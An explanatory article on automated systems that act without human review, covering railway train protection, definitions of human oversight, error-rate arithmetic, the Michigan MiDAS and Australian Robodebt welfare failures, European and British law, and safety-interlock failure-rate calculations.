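# Automated systems that act without human review: their safety record and their oversight

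## What it means for a system to act without human review

A system acts without human review when its action takes effect before any person has examined that particular case. Much ordinary machinery works this way. Equipment on a train applies the brakes when the train passes a red signal, and a relay cuts off a faulty power line before an engineer could read the alarm. Software now makes decisions about people this way too. It refuses a credit application or takes down a post, and the applicant or poster may be the first person to see the result. Developers have also begun to let software approve commands from AI agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks through actions such as running commands or editing files.

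Human review means that a person examines a particular decision and can change it. A manager who sees only weekly totals is not reviewing decisions, and neither is a clerk who sees every decision but cannot change any of them.

### The parts of an automatic action

Britain's main-line railway uses the Train Protection & Warning System (TPWS) to stop trains at red signals. Its parts are simple, and the signalling guide *Train Protection & Warning System (TPWS)* describes them in detail.

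The input comes from pairs of wire loops between the rails, one pair at the signal and usually at least one more some way before it. The loops transmit only while the signal is red, so a train approaching a green signal detects nothing. The decision logic is a timer on the train. The first loop of the approach pair starts the timer, which runs for 974 milliseconds on a passenger train. A train that reaches the second loop before the time is up is going too fast. When the loops are 20 metres apart, the limit is 46 mph, the speed at which a train covers that distance in almost exactly 974 milliseconds. At the signal, the two loops touch and the timer isn't used. The system brakes any train that crosses this pair while the signal is red. Network Rail, the company that runs the track, describes the safe speed there as effectively zero.

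The Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS) applies the emergency brake to stop a train, if possible before it reaches a point where it could hit another. British signals normally have about 180 metres of spare track beyond them for this purpose. According to the rail regulator ORR's *Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS) Fitment at Permanent Speed Restrictions* (2007), the standard equipment cannot guarantee a stop within that distance if the train is travelling above about 70 mph.

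No one reviews the case between the train reaching the first loop and the brakes coming on. Engineers decided beforehand where to lay the loops and how long the timer should run. Once the train has stopped, the driver should get clearance from the signaller before moving off again.

Engineers use the term safe state for the condition that a system moves to when it acts or fails. For a train this is standing still, though ORR points out that a needless stop can leave other trains waiting at red signals behind it, which may lower safety overall. TPWS can stop a train only when it is working. If either loop of a pair fails to transmit, the equipment on a speeding train detects nothing wrong and the train runs on. That is why ORR does not class the system as fail-safe, and why the signalling holds the previous signal at red when TPWS equipment fails. Decisions about people often have no safe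 state. A bank that freezes an account on suspicion of fraud protects the money but may leave an honest customer unable to pay the rent.

### When a person can look at the case

The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, sets out what counts as human involvement in its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). A person must be involved before the organisation applies the decision, while the outcome can still change, and must have the authority and training to change it. The guidance gives the example of a clocking-in system that flags a worker who has been late a set number of times, after which a personnel manager looks at the data and decides whether to issue a warning. Spot checks are not enough because they leave some decisions unchecked. Designing the system does not count either, because designers finish their work long before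 any real case arrives. The guidance was not yet final in November 2026, when *AdTech 3.0* (2026) listed it as forthcoming.

Supervision during the action reverses the default, so the system goes ahead unless someone steps in. How much a supervisor can do varies even among trains. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Positive train control system* (2026) describes the American equivalent of TPWS, which first warns the driver and brakes only if the driver does not respond in time. Once the brakes are on, nobody can release them until the train has stopped. A TPWS driver has a button to override the loops at the signal, for use when the signaller has given permission to pass a red light, but no button overrides the speed check on the approach.

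Review after the action takes two main forms. In sampling, or spot checks, the operator selects some past decisions for people to examine. In an appeal, the person affected asks for the decision to be reconsidered. The ICO says in *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) that an organisation cannot offer spot checks in place of appeals, because the person affected cannot start a spot check.

People who say a system has "no human review" usually mean that only the first kind is missing. British law makes the same distinction. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision about someone is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". If such a decision has serious effects, the organisation must let the person contest it and have a human being look at it. Police forces may withhold these rights for certain reasons, such as protecting an investigation,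 but must then reconsider the decision themselves as soon as they reasonably can, with a person meaningfully involved. The Act sets a lower bar for the intelligence services, whose decisions do not count as "entirely automated" as long as the process includes an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence them.

These arrangements are usually described as having a human "in the loop" or "on the loop". *Humanwashing* (2026) traces the image to robotics, where a real circuit runs from sensor to motor and back, and an engineer can extend it to pass through a person. Most decision systems have no such circuit, and the paper objects that the phrases convey little about what the person does. Baum and Laux's *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) proposes exact definitions. A person is in the loop if the output cannot take effect without their contribution, and on the loop if the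 process would finish without them but they can prevent, modify or override the result. By these definitions, a person whose sign-off is compulsory is in the loop even if they give it carelessly. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) concludes that a routine sign-off provides no oversight.

The meaning of "oversight" also varies. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) uses "control" for what happens before or during operation and "oversight" mostly for what happens afterwards or at the policy level. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (European Data Protection Supervisor, 2025) uses "oversight" mainly for people watching a system in real time. It is safer to ask in each case who checked the system, when, and what power they had to change the result.

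Some decisions in a process can have human review while others do not. In the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a study of recruitment software, most employers believed that their managers made the decisions with some help from a score. In the ICO's case study, a hiring manager trained to review every candidate reads the applications that the software marks green but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, although the manager clicked the button each time.

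### Three kinds of decision logic

How much anyone can know about a system before it acts depends largely on what connects its input to its action.

TPWS acts when a train passes over two loops in the right order within a set time. Engineers can write down this whole condition and test it by running trains over the loops at every speed that matters. Manheim and Homewood give the fuel injector pump as another such device, one that works too fast for any human to oversee. They argue that a system can do without human oversight only if its designers have formalised all the situations in which its limits must hold, which control engineers routinely do for narrow devices.

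A complete specification can still contain a mistake. When rail companies first fitted the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS) near the buffers at terminal stations, it often stopped trains that were well under the speed limit. Some trains crossed the first loop so slowly that they were still detecting it when the timer ran out. The timer then restarted, and the train reached the second loop before it ran out again. The equipment worked as specified, but nobody had considered trains that slow. A smaller loop fixed the problem from 2002.

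Another kind of system applies written rules to records. A rule that issues a warning after five late arrivals is as definite as a timer, and a tester can feed it every combination of inputs and compare the results with the text. This test cannot show whether the records are true. If the clocking-in machine loses an entry, the system can apply the rule correctly and still warn someone for a late arrival that never happened. Some protective systems share this weakness. The American train system calculates a braking curve from the train's speed and weight, the track's slope and curvature, and the speed limits in an onboard database, so it depends on that database being right.

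When a payment terminal rejects a type of card that the shop has chosen not to accept, the ICO treats the decision as legally the shop's own, because the terminal evaluates nothing about the customer. The terminal still acts without human review by the definition at the start of this section, because the refusal takes effect before anyone has looked at the case.

A learned model has no written rule to test against. Its developers train it on past cases to produce a formula that scores new ones. The ICO gives the example of a lettings platform that scores would-be tenants on their letting history, landlords' ratings, payment behaviour and "behavioural signals", then uses the score to decide whether to let them the property. Testers can run such a model on cases whose right answers they know and count the mistakes, but the results apply to new cases only to the extent that those cases resemble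 the old ones. The EDPS cites a fatal crash in 2016, in which a Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky, and attributes it to conditions that were scarce in the training data. The EDPS adds that a model may continue to operate even when its measured uncertainty is high, unless someone has built in a way for it to stop or hand over control.

Manheim and Homewood conclude that once the context can change, or the range of possible actions has no firm boundary, it is impossible to design controls that limit failures. That seems right about guaranteed limits, but an operator can still measure how often a model errs and restrict what it can do when it does. In practice, many systems combine a learned model that produces a score with a written rule that fixes what happens when the score is above a certain value.

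### Counting right and wrong actions

That value is the threshold, the score or reading above which the system acts. In TPWS, the threshold is a speed set by the distance between the loops. Increasing that distance from 20 to 28.3 metres raises the threshold for passenger trains from 46 to 65 mph.

A demand is an occasion when the system should act. Failing to act on a demand is a missed action, which statisticians call a false negative. If the system acts when it should not, that is a needless action, which statisticians call a false positive and engineers call a spurious trip. The invented counts below are for bank software that checks 10,000 payments and blocks those it scores as fraudulent.

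| | Software blocked the payment | Software let the payment through |
|---|---|---|
| **Payment was fraudulent** | 80 (correct actions) | 20 (missed actions) |
| **Payment was honest** | 120 (needless actions) | 9,780 (correctly left alone) |

The base rate is the share of all cases that call for action, here 100 in 10,000, or 1%. Recall is the share of those cases in which the system acted, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Safety engineers usually quote the chance that a protective system fails to act when needed, which here would be 20%. Precision is the share of the system's actions that were correct. The software blocked 200 payments, 80 of them correctly, so its precision is 40%, and most of the customers it stopped had done nothing wrong.

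Overall accuracy hides this. The software handled 9,860 of the 10,000 payments correctly, or 98.6%, but a program that never blocked anything would have been right 99% of the time.

Precision also changes with the base rate, even when the software stays the same. If 10% of 10,000 payments were fraudulent, and the software still caught 80% of the fraud and blocked about 1.2% of honest payments, it would block 800 fraudulent payments and about 109 honest ones, for a precision of 88%. A precision figure from one setting is therefore a poor guide to precision in another where events that call for action are rarer.

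A real operator would not know every figure in the table. Customers complain when their payments are wrongly blocked, so the errors in the left-hand column tend to be discovered. The 20 missed frauds are among 9,800 payments that nobody had reason to review, and a bank learns of one only if a victim reports it or someone checks those payments.

### Why people delegate

Some machines act without human review because a person would be too slow. A TPWS timer runs for about a second, and the train would pass the signal before a person could examine the case. In offices, the reasons are volume and cost. The ICO found that hiring managers relied on scores when they received large numbers of applications, and it observes that developers design these tools to save human labour. It also cites a survey by the background-checking firm Zinc of 1,000 people working in personnel and recruitment in the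 UK, in which 37% said they had fully automated rejections.

The third reason is that rules treat cases more consistently than people do. The American train-control system is meant to catch the lapses of tired or distracted crews. Congress required it after a run of accidents that included the 2008 collision at Chatsworth, California, in which 25 people died. Putting a person back into the process can undo some of the gains from automation. EDPS quotes a warning from Crootof and colleagues that such combinations may join human slowness and bias with machine inflexibility. But the same consistency means that a faulty rule is wrong in the same way every time it applies.

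People still have a good deal of work to do when a system acts without human review, most of it before or after the action. Someone must first choose which actions the system may take alone and set how often it may fail. Engineers must keep the safeguards separate enough that one fault cannot disable them all, and tune the threshold to balance missed actions against needless ones. Once the system is running, its operators must limit the damage a single error can do, measure how often errors occur, and correct them through appeals and audits. They must also decide where, if anywhere, a human reviewer would improve the results. A team that lets software approve an AI agent's commands has the same tasks.

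## Deciding which actions a system may take alone

Almost any office could save labour by automating a task, so the prospect of saving labour does not help much in choosing which tasks to automate. Caetano, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *De-Risking Automated Decisions*, advise organisations to ask whether AI belongs in a task at all before asking how to use it there. They also report, from discussions with risk and compliance staff, that organisations have an incentive to underestimate the risk when the assessment leaves room for discretion. Basing the assessment on questions about plain facts leaves less room for this.

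### Questions to ask before delegating

Whether a system should act alone depends partly on whether a person has time to review the action. There is no time for review when a train is speeding, but a benefit claim can wait a day or a month. An agency that automates such claims is saving labour, so it cannot excuse errors by citing the need for speed.

The next questions are whether people can define the condition that justifies the action and whether the system can detect it. Excess speed meets both requirements. Fraud can be defined, but the definition includes an intention to deceive, which payroll records don't show. A system that penalises fraud therefore has to rely on indirect evidence, such as a mismatch between two records, and it will be wrong whenever the mismatch has an innocent cause.

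A safe state, such as a stopped train, limits the harm if the system is wrong or lacks information. Designers should also check what the system does when an input never arrives, since missing replies and lost letters are common in offices.

Whether a system should act alone depends partly on whether the operator can undo a wrong action and who is harmed in the meantime. An agency can refund money years later, but the refund will not restore a home that the claimant lost while waiting. It also matters whether the error affects the operator. A railway soon notices a needless stop because its own trains run late, but a benefits agency that takes money from the wrong person loses nothing at the time and may not learn of the mistake.

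| | Train brake (TPWS) | Removal of a post | Penalty for benefit fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Is there time for a person?** | No | Sometimes, but a post can spread quickly | Yes, weeks or months |
| **Can someone state the condition?** | Yes, a speed | Yes for a copy of a known banned image, only roughly for a threat | Yes, but it includes intent |
| **Can the system sense it?** | Yes | Partly, since context is often missing | No, it detects only a mismatch in records |
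| **Is there a safe state?** | Yes, a stopped train | Partly, since hiding a post also silences its author | No, the penalty itself does the harm |
| **Can the operator undo a wrong action?** | Yes, in minutes | Yes, though the audience may have moved on | The money, but not what followed from losing it |
| **Who bears it meanwhile?** | Passengers and the railway | The author | The claimant |

These answers should be considered together rather than added up into a score. If nobody has time to step in, the other answers all need to be good, because no one will catch an error before it takes effect. One bad answer is reason enough for a person to examine the case first when there is time.

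It often helps to split an action between the system and a person. The system can safely flag a record or ask for a payslip by itself, because those steps are easy to undo, and leave the penalty to a person. In nearly the same example, EDPS says that a welfare system that finds a conflict between income records and what the claimant declared should alert a human operator and, where necessary, hand over the case.

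### Michigan's automated fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which could take a fraud case from first suspicion to collecting money without human review. The agency was short of funds. Carr (2024) notes in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* that the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and that the state's auditor thought it might have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments.

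The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC* (2020) later described the process step by step. When an employer's wage records did not match a claim, the software sent the claimant a questionnaire. Claimants had 10 days to answer if they dealt with the agency online and 14 if they used paper. If no answer came in time, the software, which could not distinguish a lie from a mistake, recorded that the claimant had knowingly and intentionally misled the agency. Answering could lead to the same result, because certain multiple-choice options triggered a fraud finding even if the claimant also indicated that the false information was unintentional.

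The agency created many of the mismatches itself. According to an earlier opinion of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, the agency averaged a claimant's income over a whole quarter and assigned an equal share to each week, even when the claimant had truthfully reported earning nothing in some weeks. Someone who worked in January and February, lost the job and claimed benefits in March would appear to have been earning throughout March.

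Claimants found to have committed fraud had to repay the benefits plus a penalty of twice that amount, or four times if the amount was $500 or more. Patti Jo Cahoo, one of the people who sued, was billed $7,095 for benefits and $28,380 as a penalty. An agency examiner had opened her case in May 2014, and the software then posted a questionnaire to her online account. She had stopped claiming benefits the year before and says she did not know about the questionnaire. Because she had not replied, the agency found more than a year later that she had committed fraud. The previous version of the questionnaire had warned claimants that not replying could lead to a fraud finding, but the new one did not.

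Claimants had 30 days to appeal. After that, the software issued a demand for payment and then intercepted their tax refunds. If the refunds did not cover the debt, the agency took money from their wages.

CSG Government Solutions, a consulting firm, had suggested to the agency that the software should only recommend decisions, which an examiner would then review. But it also proposed that examiners who disagreed with the software should need a manager's approval, and that the agency should change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud. Caetano and colleagues count front-line judgement like the examiners' among the controls that an organisation loses when it automates.

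The agency switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015 because staff had told its director, Sharon Moffett-Massey, that the system was finding fraud too often, according to her evidence as summarised in the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*. The following month, a US Department of Labor official warned her that an automated system may not make such findings. She replied that her staff had searched the rules and found no such limit. The Department of Labor formally ruled against the practice in November.

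### How many of the findings were wrong

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency then reviewed the fraud findings from the MiDAS period that nobody had appealed. It reported the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| How the agency had reached the finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
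| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Most accounts of MiDAS give an error rate of 93%, which comes from an earlier stage of the review. The Associated Press (2017) reported in January that the state had overturned 20,965 of the 22,427 cases reviewed so far, and attributed the percentage to Sander Levin, the congressman who had asked for the inquiry. The final figure of 85% is the better one to use because it covers nearly twice as many computer-only cases. By either figure, most of the people the software labelled as fraudsters should not have been.

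The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency explained that in most of the reversed fraud cases, the person had not been entitled to the benefits but had not meant to commit fraud. Other reversals show only that the evidence was inadequate. In a partial count of the cases in which staff had taken some part, 72% of reversals involved wages that the agency had averaged over a quarter (*Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, 2017). Reviewers reversed those findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, and employers often did not.

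It was not always clear whether a person or the software had made a finding. MiDAS's log used the word "batch" to mark each step the software had taken by itself. A state witness who had examined one claimant's file believed that an examiner had made the findings, but the log marked the deciding steps as "batch". Those steps had happened within seconds of each other, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

Compensating claimants took years. The agency said in 2017 that it was refunding more than $20.8 million. Claimants had also begun a class action in 2015, which the state settled for $20 million. The settlement covered only about 3,000 people because the state's supreme court had limited the case to those from whom the agency first took money on or after March 9, 2015 (State of Michigan, 2022). A court approved the payments in January 2024. Carr reports that by then some claimants had lost homes or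 gone bankrupt, and some were still failing credit checks.

Cahoo and three others fared worse in a separate federal case, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (FindLaw). The appeals court held that two agency supervisors were immune because all four people had received notices and a chance to appeal before the state took any money from them, and no earlier case had clearly established that this was inadequate. An official can therefore avoid liability on the grounds that an appeal was available, even if the affected person did not know to use it.

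### Robodebt and the averaging of income

Australia made the same error with wages on a larger scale. Its Robodebt scheme took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, and treated the result as what the person had earned while receiving benefits. The scheme used this average unless the person produced evidence that it was wrong.

An invented case with a simplified benefit rule shows how this creates a debt. Suppose the full benefit is A$550 a fortnight, and the government deducts 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100. A woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the second half. She truthfully reports no income and correctly receives the full A$550 for each of 13 fortnights.

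Her tax record shows A$26,000 for the year. Dividing that by 26 gives an income of A$1,000 for every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. At that income, the rule deducts half of A$900, or A$450, leaving a benefit of A$100. She appears to have been overpaid A$450 in each of those 13 fortnights. The total is a debt of A$5,850 that she does not owe.

Income averaging works only for people with a steady income, which few people on benefits have. According to government data in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, fewer than 3% of people on youth payments and around 5% of people on Newstart, the main unemployment benefit, had a stable income over a year. Among the rest, more than 80% had periods when their income was over A$200 a fortnight above or below their average.

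Officials had averaged incomes before, but the Royal Commission found that they did so relatively seldom and usually with the recipient's agreement, according to the legal magazine LSJ. A lawyer told the magazine that the legal objection to averaging is that an annual figure cannot establish what someone earned in a particular past fortnight. The rule for when someone owed a debt was clear, but it depended on fortnightly income, which the government's data did not contain.

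The Robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to The Adviser's *Robodebt victims set to share in record $475m settlement*. The government recovered money by reducing current benefits, sending in debt collectors and taking tax refunds, according to a passage from the inquiry reproduced by Self-Employed Australia.

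That inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), made 57 recommendations. Its central finding, quoted in the Australian Government's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, was that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". According to the BBC's *Record payout for victims of 'illegal and immoral' Australian welfare scheme*, the commission heard that the scheme had led to at least three suicides, and it uncovered evidence that senior officials knew the scheme was unlawful. For automated decisions in general, the commission wanted the government to tell people when they are subject to one and how to challenge it, iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* reports.

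In 2020 the government agreed to repay A$751 million it had collected and to add A$112 million in interest, according to a timeline in The Conversation. The broadcaster SBS values that settlement at A$1.8 billion, most of it for clearing unlawful debts. In September 2025 the government agreed to a further A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation. That agreement still needed court approval when RNZ (2025) put the total cost at A$2.4 billion.

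### What the law requires

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This prohibits such decisions unless they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

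In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice closed a loophole in this rule. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay and supplies the scores to lenders, who it argued made the decisions. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise a refused borrower could be left without an explanation, because the lender could not explain the score and the agency would not have to. The court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not the person objects. The EDPS similarly recommends that organisations treat a system as if it were acting autonomously where staff rely heavily on its recommendations.

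Britain has relaxed the prohibition it inherited from the EU. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, an organisation may make solely automated decisions with significant effects on almost any lawful basis, provided it tells the person about the decision and lets them make representations, challenge it and obtain human intervention. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as information about health, ethnic origin or religious belief. For most decisions, British law therefore permits the automated action and relies on correction afterwards, so the person bears the effects of any error until it is corrected.

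Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of "high-risk" AI systems to build them so that people can oversee them effectively. These include systems for hiring, scoring creditworthiness, and deciding whether to grant, reduce or reclaim public benefits. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 14 does not generally require anyone to review each decision. The main exception is remote identification of people from their faces or other biometric data, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

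When the Act passed in 2024, these duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the date to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and benefits, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Organisations should confirm the date in the current consolidated text before planning around it.

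Article 14 would probably not cover a European version of MiDAS or Robodebt, because the Act's preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, and both systems fit that description. The judge in the Michigan case called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". Article 22 of the GDPR applies to automated processing of personal data of any kind, including processing by such software.

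### The case for and against a right to human review

A human reviewer can find out things that the records do not contain. In the Michigan agency's partial count, 15% of the reversals came after staff reached the claimant and learned something new, and another 7.5% relied on information that arrived after the original decision. Rerunning the software on the old data would have corrected none of these. Review also requires someone to give reasons. Carr writes that when claimants challenged the accusations, their lawyers discovered that neither the agency nor the state could produce evidence to support the charges. An examiner who had to justify each finding would have discovered the lack of evidence at the start.

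The review reversed 44% of the findings that an investigator had handled and 85% of the others. This difference seems to support the argument too, but it does not measure how much investigators improved the decisions, because the agency did not refer cases to them at random and may have sent them the stronger ones.

The same figures are also the main argument against relying on human review. Investigators handled more than 22,000 of these cases, and the agency still had to reverse 44% of the findings. Staff could make findings themselves, but they used the same decision rules as the software, including the rule that silence meant fraud. A reviewer who applies a faulty rule will get the same wrong result as the software and take longer to reach it. Experiments have also found that people tend to accept a machine's wrong suggestions. The EDPS cites one in which radiologists became much less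 accurate when the AI advising them was wrong.

Human review has drawbacks even when the rule is sound. Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making* lists efficiency, accuracy and consistency among the potential benefits of automation, and compulsory review reduces efficiency and consistency. Review on request takes less work, but it helps only people who know a decision has been made. In Michigan, some notices went to addresses that claimants had left years before.

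Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice After the Robodebt Royal Commission* that Australia's reforms since the inquiry protect individual rights better but do little about the more powerful structural causes of such failures. Income averaging fits that argument because it produced the same kind of error in hundreds of thousands of cases, and a right to review would have required each person to discover and prove the error separately.

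A right to human review is therefore most useful where facts outside the records could change the result, and it helps much less when the rule itself is bad. Michigan eventually dealt with both problems. The Michigan Legislature's *Enrolled House Bill No. 4982* (2016) forbids the agency to find fraud solely because a computer has identified a discrepancy. An employee must examine the facts and independently determine that the violation was wilful or intentional. The law also bars the agency from using averaged quarterly wages to reduce benefits. For benefit years from May 2017, the agency must have weekly wage information from the employer before it can find fraud based on unreported earnings.

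## Setting how often a safety interlock may fail

Once an organisation lets a system act alone, someone has to decide how often it may fail to act. Refineries and chemical plants have a well-developed method for this because they depend on interlocks, protective devices that block or stop an operation unless specified conditions are met. A typical interlock measures the pressure in a vessel and closes the inlet valve when the pressure gets too high. An interlock can go years without being needed, so operators learn very little from daily use about whether it still works.

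The method comes from two standards published by the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). IEC 61508 covers electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems in general. According to The 61508 Association's *What is IEC 61508?*, manufacturers now use it mainly to develop products such as controllers and instruments, while particular industries have their own standards based on it. IEC 61511 is the standard for process plants. IEC (2016) says the standard's purpose is to ensure that people can rely on an automatic shutdown system to bring the process to a safe state or keep it there.

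### From a tolerable accident rate to a required failure rate

Engineers start with the hazard, such as a vessel bursting, and estimate how often the plant will need the interlock to act (the demand frequency). The company also decides how often it could tolerate the accident. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* explains that dividing the tolerable accident frequency by the demand frequency gives the required probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that the interlock does not act when needed.

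Suppose the cooling on a vessel fails about once in 10 years and the pressure then rises past the safe limit. The company will tolerate a burst vessel no more than once in 20,000 years. The interlock may therefore fail on at most 1 demand in 2,000, a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.0005. This assumes that nothing else, such as a relief valve, would prevent the burst.

Both inputs need as much scrutiny as the interlock. The tolerable frequency is a judgement about how much harm is acceptable, so it cannot be calculated. The demand frequency is an estimate. If the cooling fails every 5 years rather than every 10, the vessel will burst twice as often as planned, even if the interlock performs as specified.

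IEC 61508 groups the required probability of failure on demand (PFD) into four safety integrity levels (SILs). The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) lists each level with the risk reduction it represents.

| Level | Average PFD | Accidents reduced by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| **SIL 1** | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| **SIL 2** | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| **SIL 3** | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
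| **SIL 4** | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

The vessel needs a SIL 3 interlock, but the specification should also give the required PFD, because some PFDs within SIL 3 are too high for this vessel. With an interlock whose PFD is 0.0009, for example, the vessel would burst about once in 11,000 years.

These bands are for functions that are called on no more than once a year. For functions that act more often or continuously, the standard limits dangerous failures per hour instead. Intertek (2026) gives the SIL 4 range as between one in a hundred million and one in a billion per hour. In a chapter published by RVS-BI, the author objects to calling this a frequency because such systems generally run for far fewer than a hundred million hours.

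### The failure rate of one channel

A channel is the complete chain from the sensor through the logic to the valve. Some faults are obvious, for example because they set off an alarm, and others close the valve needlessly. The dangerous faults stop the channel from working without any visible sign. A valve stuck open looks the same as one that is meant to be open, until a test or a real demand reveals the fault.

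Let λ be the rate of these undetected dangerous failures and T the time between tests. If a test finds every fault and technicians repair it at once, the channel starts each interval in working order. The chance that it has failed by time t is about λt, as long as that number is small. It rises in a straight line from zero just after one test to λT just before the next. A demand may come at any moment, so the average PFD is halfway up the line:

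PFD of one channel = λT / 2

If the channel fails once per million hours and is tested every year (8,760 hours), λT is 0.00876 and the PFD is about 0.0044, so the channel would miss roughly 1 demand in 230. The vessel above would then burst about once in 2,300 years, far more often than the company will accept.

More frequent testing helps because a fault stays hidden for less time. Monthly tests would reduce the PFD to about 0.0004, which meets the target, but this figure leaves out the time spent testing, when a channel often cannot act. *Reliability Study* (Eide, Beck and colleagues, 1998), an analysis of the automatic shutdown systems on American Westinghouse reactors, assumed that testing and maintenance disabled each half of the logic for two hours every other month, or 0.14% of the time. If a monthly test disabled the vessel's only channel for two hours while the plant kept running,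 the channel would be unavailable for about 0.27% of the time. That would raise the total PFD to about 0.003 and cancel most of the improvement.

### Two channels and the faults they share

A second channel protects the vessel if either channel can close off the inlet by itself. Engineers call this one-out-of-two voting. The interlock now misses a demand only when both channels have failed. If they fail independently, the chance of that at time t is λt multiplied by λt. Averaging this over the interval gives:

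PFD of two independent channels = (λT)² / 3

The result is slightly higher than the square of the one-channel figure, (λT)² / 4, because both channels are most likely to be faulty late in the interval, which makes their faults more likely to overlap. With the same numbers as before, the PFD is about 0.00003, roughly 1/170 of the one-channel figure.

Real channels rarely fail independently. They may contain the same model of valve or share a power supply, and the same technician may have calibrated both of them wrongly. Engineers represent such common-cause failures with a fraction, β, of all dangerous failures that disable both channels together. For that fraction, the second channel is no help at all:

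PFD of two channels = β × λT / 2 + ((1 − β) × λT)² / 3

With β at 10%, shared faults contribute 0.00044 to the PFD and independent faults contribute 0.00002, for a total of about 0.0005. Multiplying each PFD by the demand frequency of once in 10 years gives the accident frequency.

| Design | PFD | The vessel bursts about once in |
|---|---|---|
| **One channel** | 0.0044 | 2,300 years |
| **Two channels, fully independent** | 0.00003 | 390,000 years |
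| **Two channels, 10% of failures shared** | 0.0005 | 22,000 years |

The realistic design just meets the company's target. Assuming independence makes the design appear 18 times safer, although the equipment could be identical. A third channel of the same kind would hardly change the result, because the 0.00044 from shared failures would remain. Reducing β would help more, for example by using a different make of valve in each channel or having different people maintain them.

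In workshop material from The 61508 Association, the consultant Ian Dolan remarks that engineers typically adopt the most conservative values of β without a proper evaluation. Designers then get no credit for making the channels more different.

### Voting and needless shutdowns

With one-out-of-two voting, a false signal from either channel shuts the plant down. Requiring both channels to agree prevents most of these needless trips, but then a single dead channel disables the interlock. With three channels, any two of which can trip the plant, the interlock still works if one channel is dead or signals falsely.

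The table extends the same example. Each channel is tested yearly and has one undetected dangerous failure per million hours. It also gives a false signal once every 10 years, which technicians clear within three days. One in ten failures of each type affects all the channels at once.

| Trip rule | PFD | Needless shutdown about once in |
|---|---|---|
| **One channel** | 0.0044 | 10 years |
| **Either of two** | 0.0005 | 5 years |
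| **Both of two** | 0.0083 | 100 years |
| **Any two of three** | 0.0005 | 100 years |

Without common-cause failures, two-out-of-three voting would miss three times as many demands as one-out-of-two, because three pairs of channels could fail instead of one. Common-cause failures make the two rates nearly equal here, so adding a third channel and switching to two-out-of-three voting gives the plant nearly all the protection of one-out-of-two with about a twentieth of the needless shutdowns.

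In the study by Eide and colleagues, a typical Westinghouse reactor has four channels for most of its trip signals, and any two can shut the reactor down. Technicians can bypass one channel for testing, and any two of the remaining three can still shut the reactor down.

A plant can also use different rules in different parts of one interlock. In Dolan's worked example for The 61508 Association, two of three pressure sensors must agree, the processors are duplicated, and either of two valves can stop the flow. The interlock fails if any of these three parts fails, so Dolan adds their PFDs, which gives a total of 0.0013. The valves account for about 80% of that and the processors for less than 1%, so spending money on better processors would do little to lower the total.

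Dolan then relaxed two convenient assumptions. Using a larger common-cause fraction for the group of three sensors cut the risk reduction factor from 777 to 717, and allowing for imperfect tests cut it to 295. In the example, the yearly test closes the valve and times it but does not check for internal leaks, so a leaking valve can pass every year. Such leaks make up 15% of the valve's failures. All three results fall within SIL 2, although the last implies more than twice as many accidents as the first.

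### How much evidence a low failure rate needs

All of these figures come from a model. To check one against experience, someone has to count demands. If the true PFD is p, the chance of getting through n demands without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for a small p gives:

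95% upper bound on the PFD ≈ 3 / n

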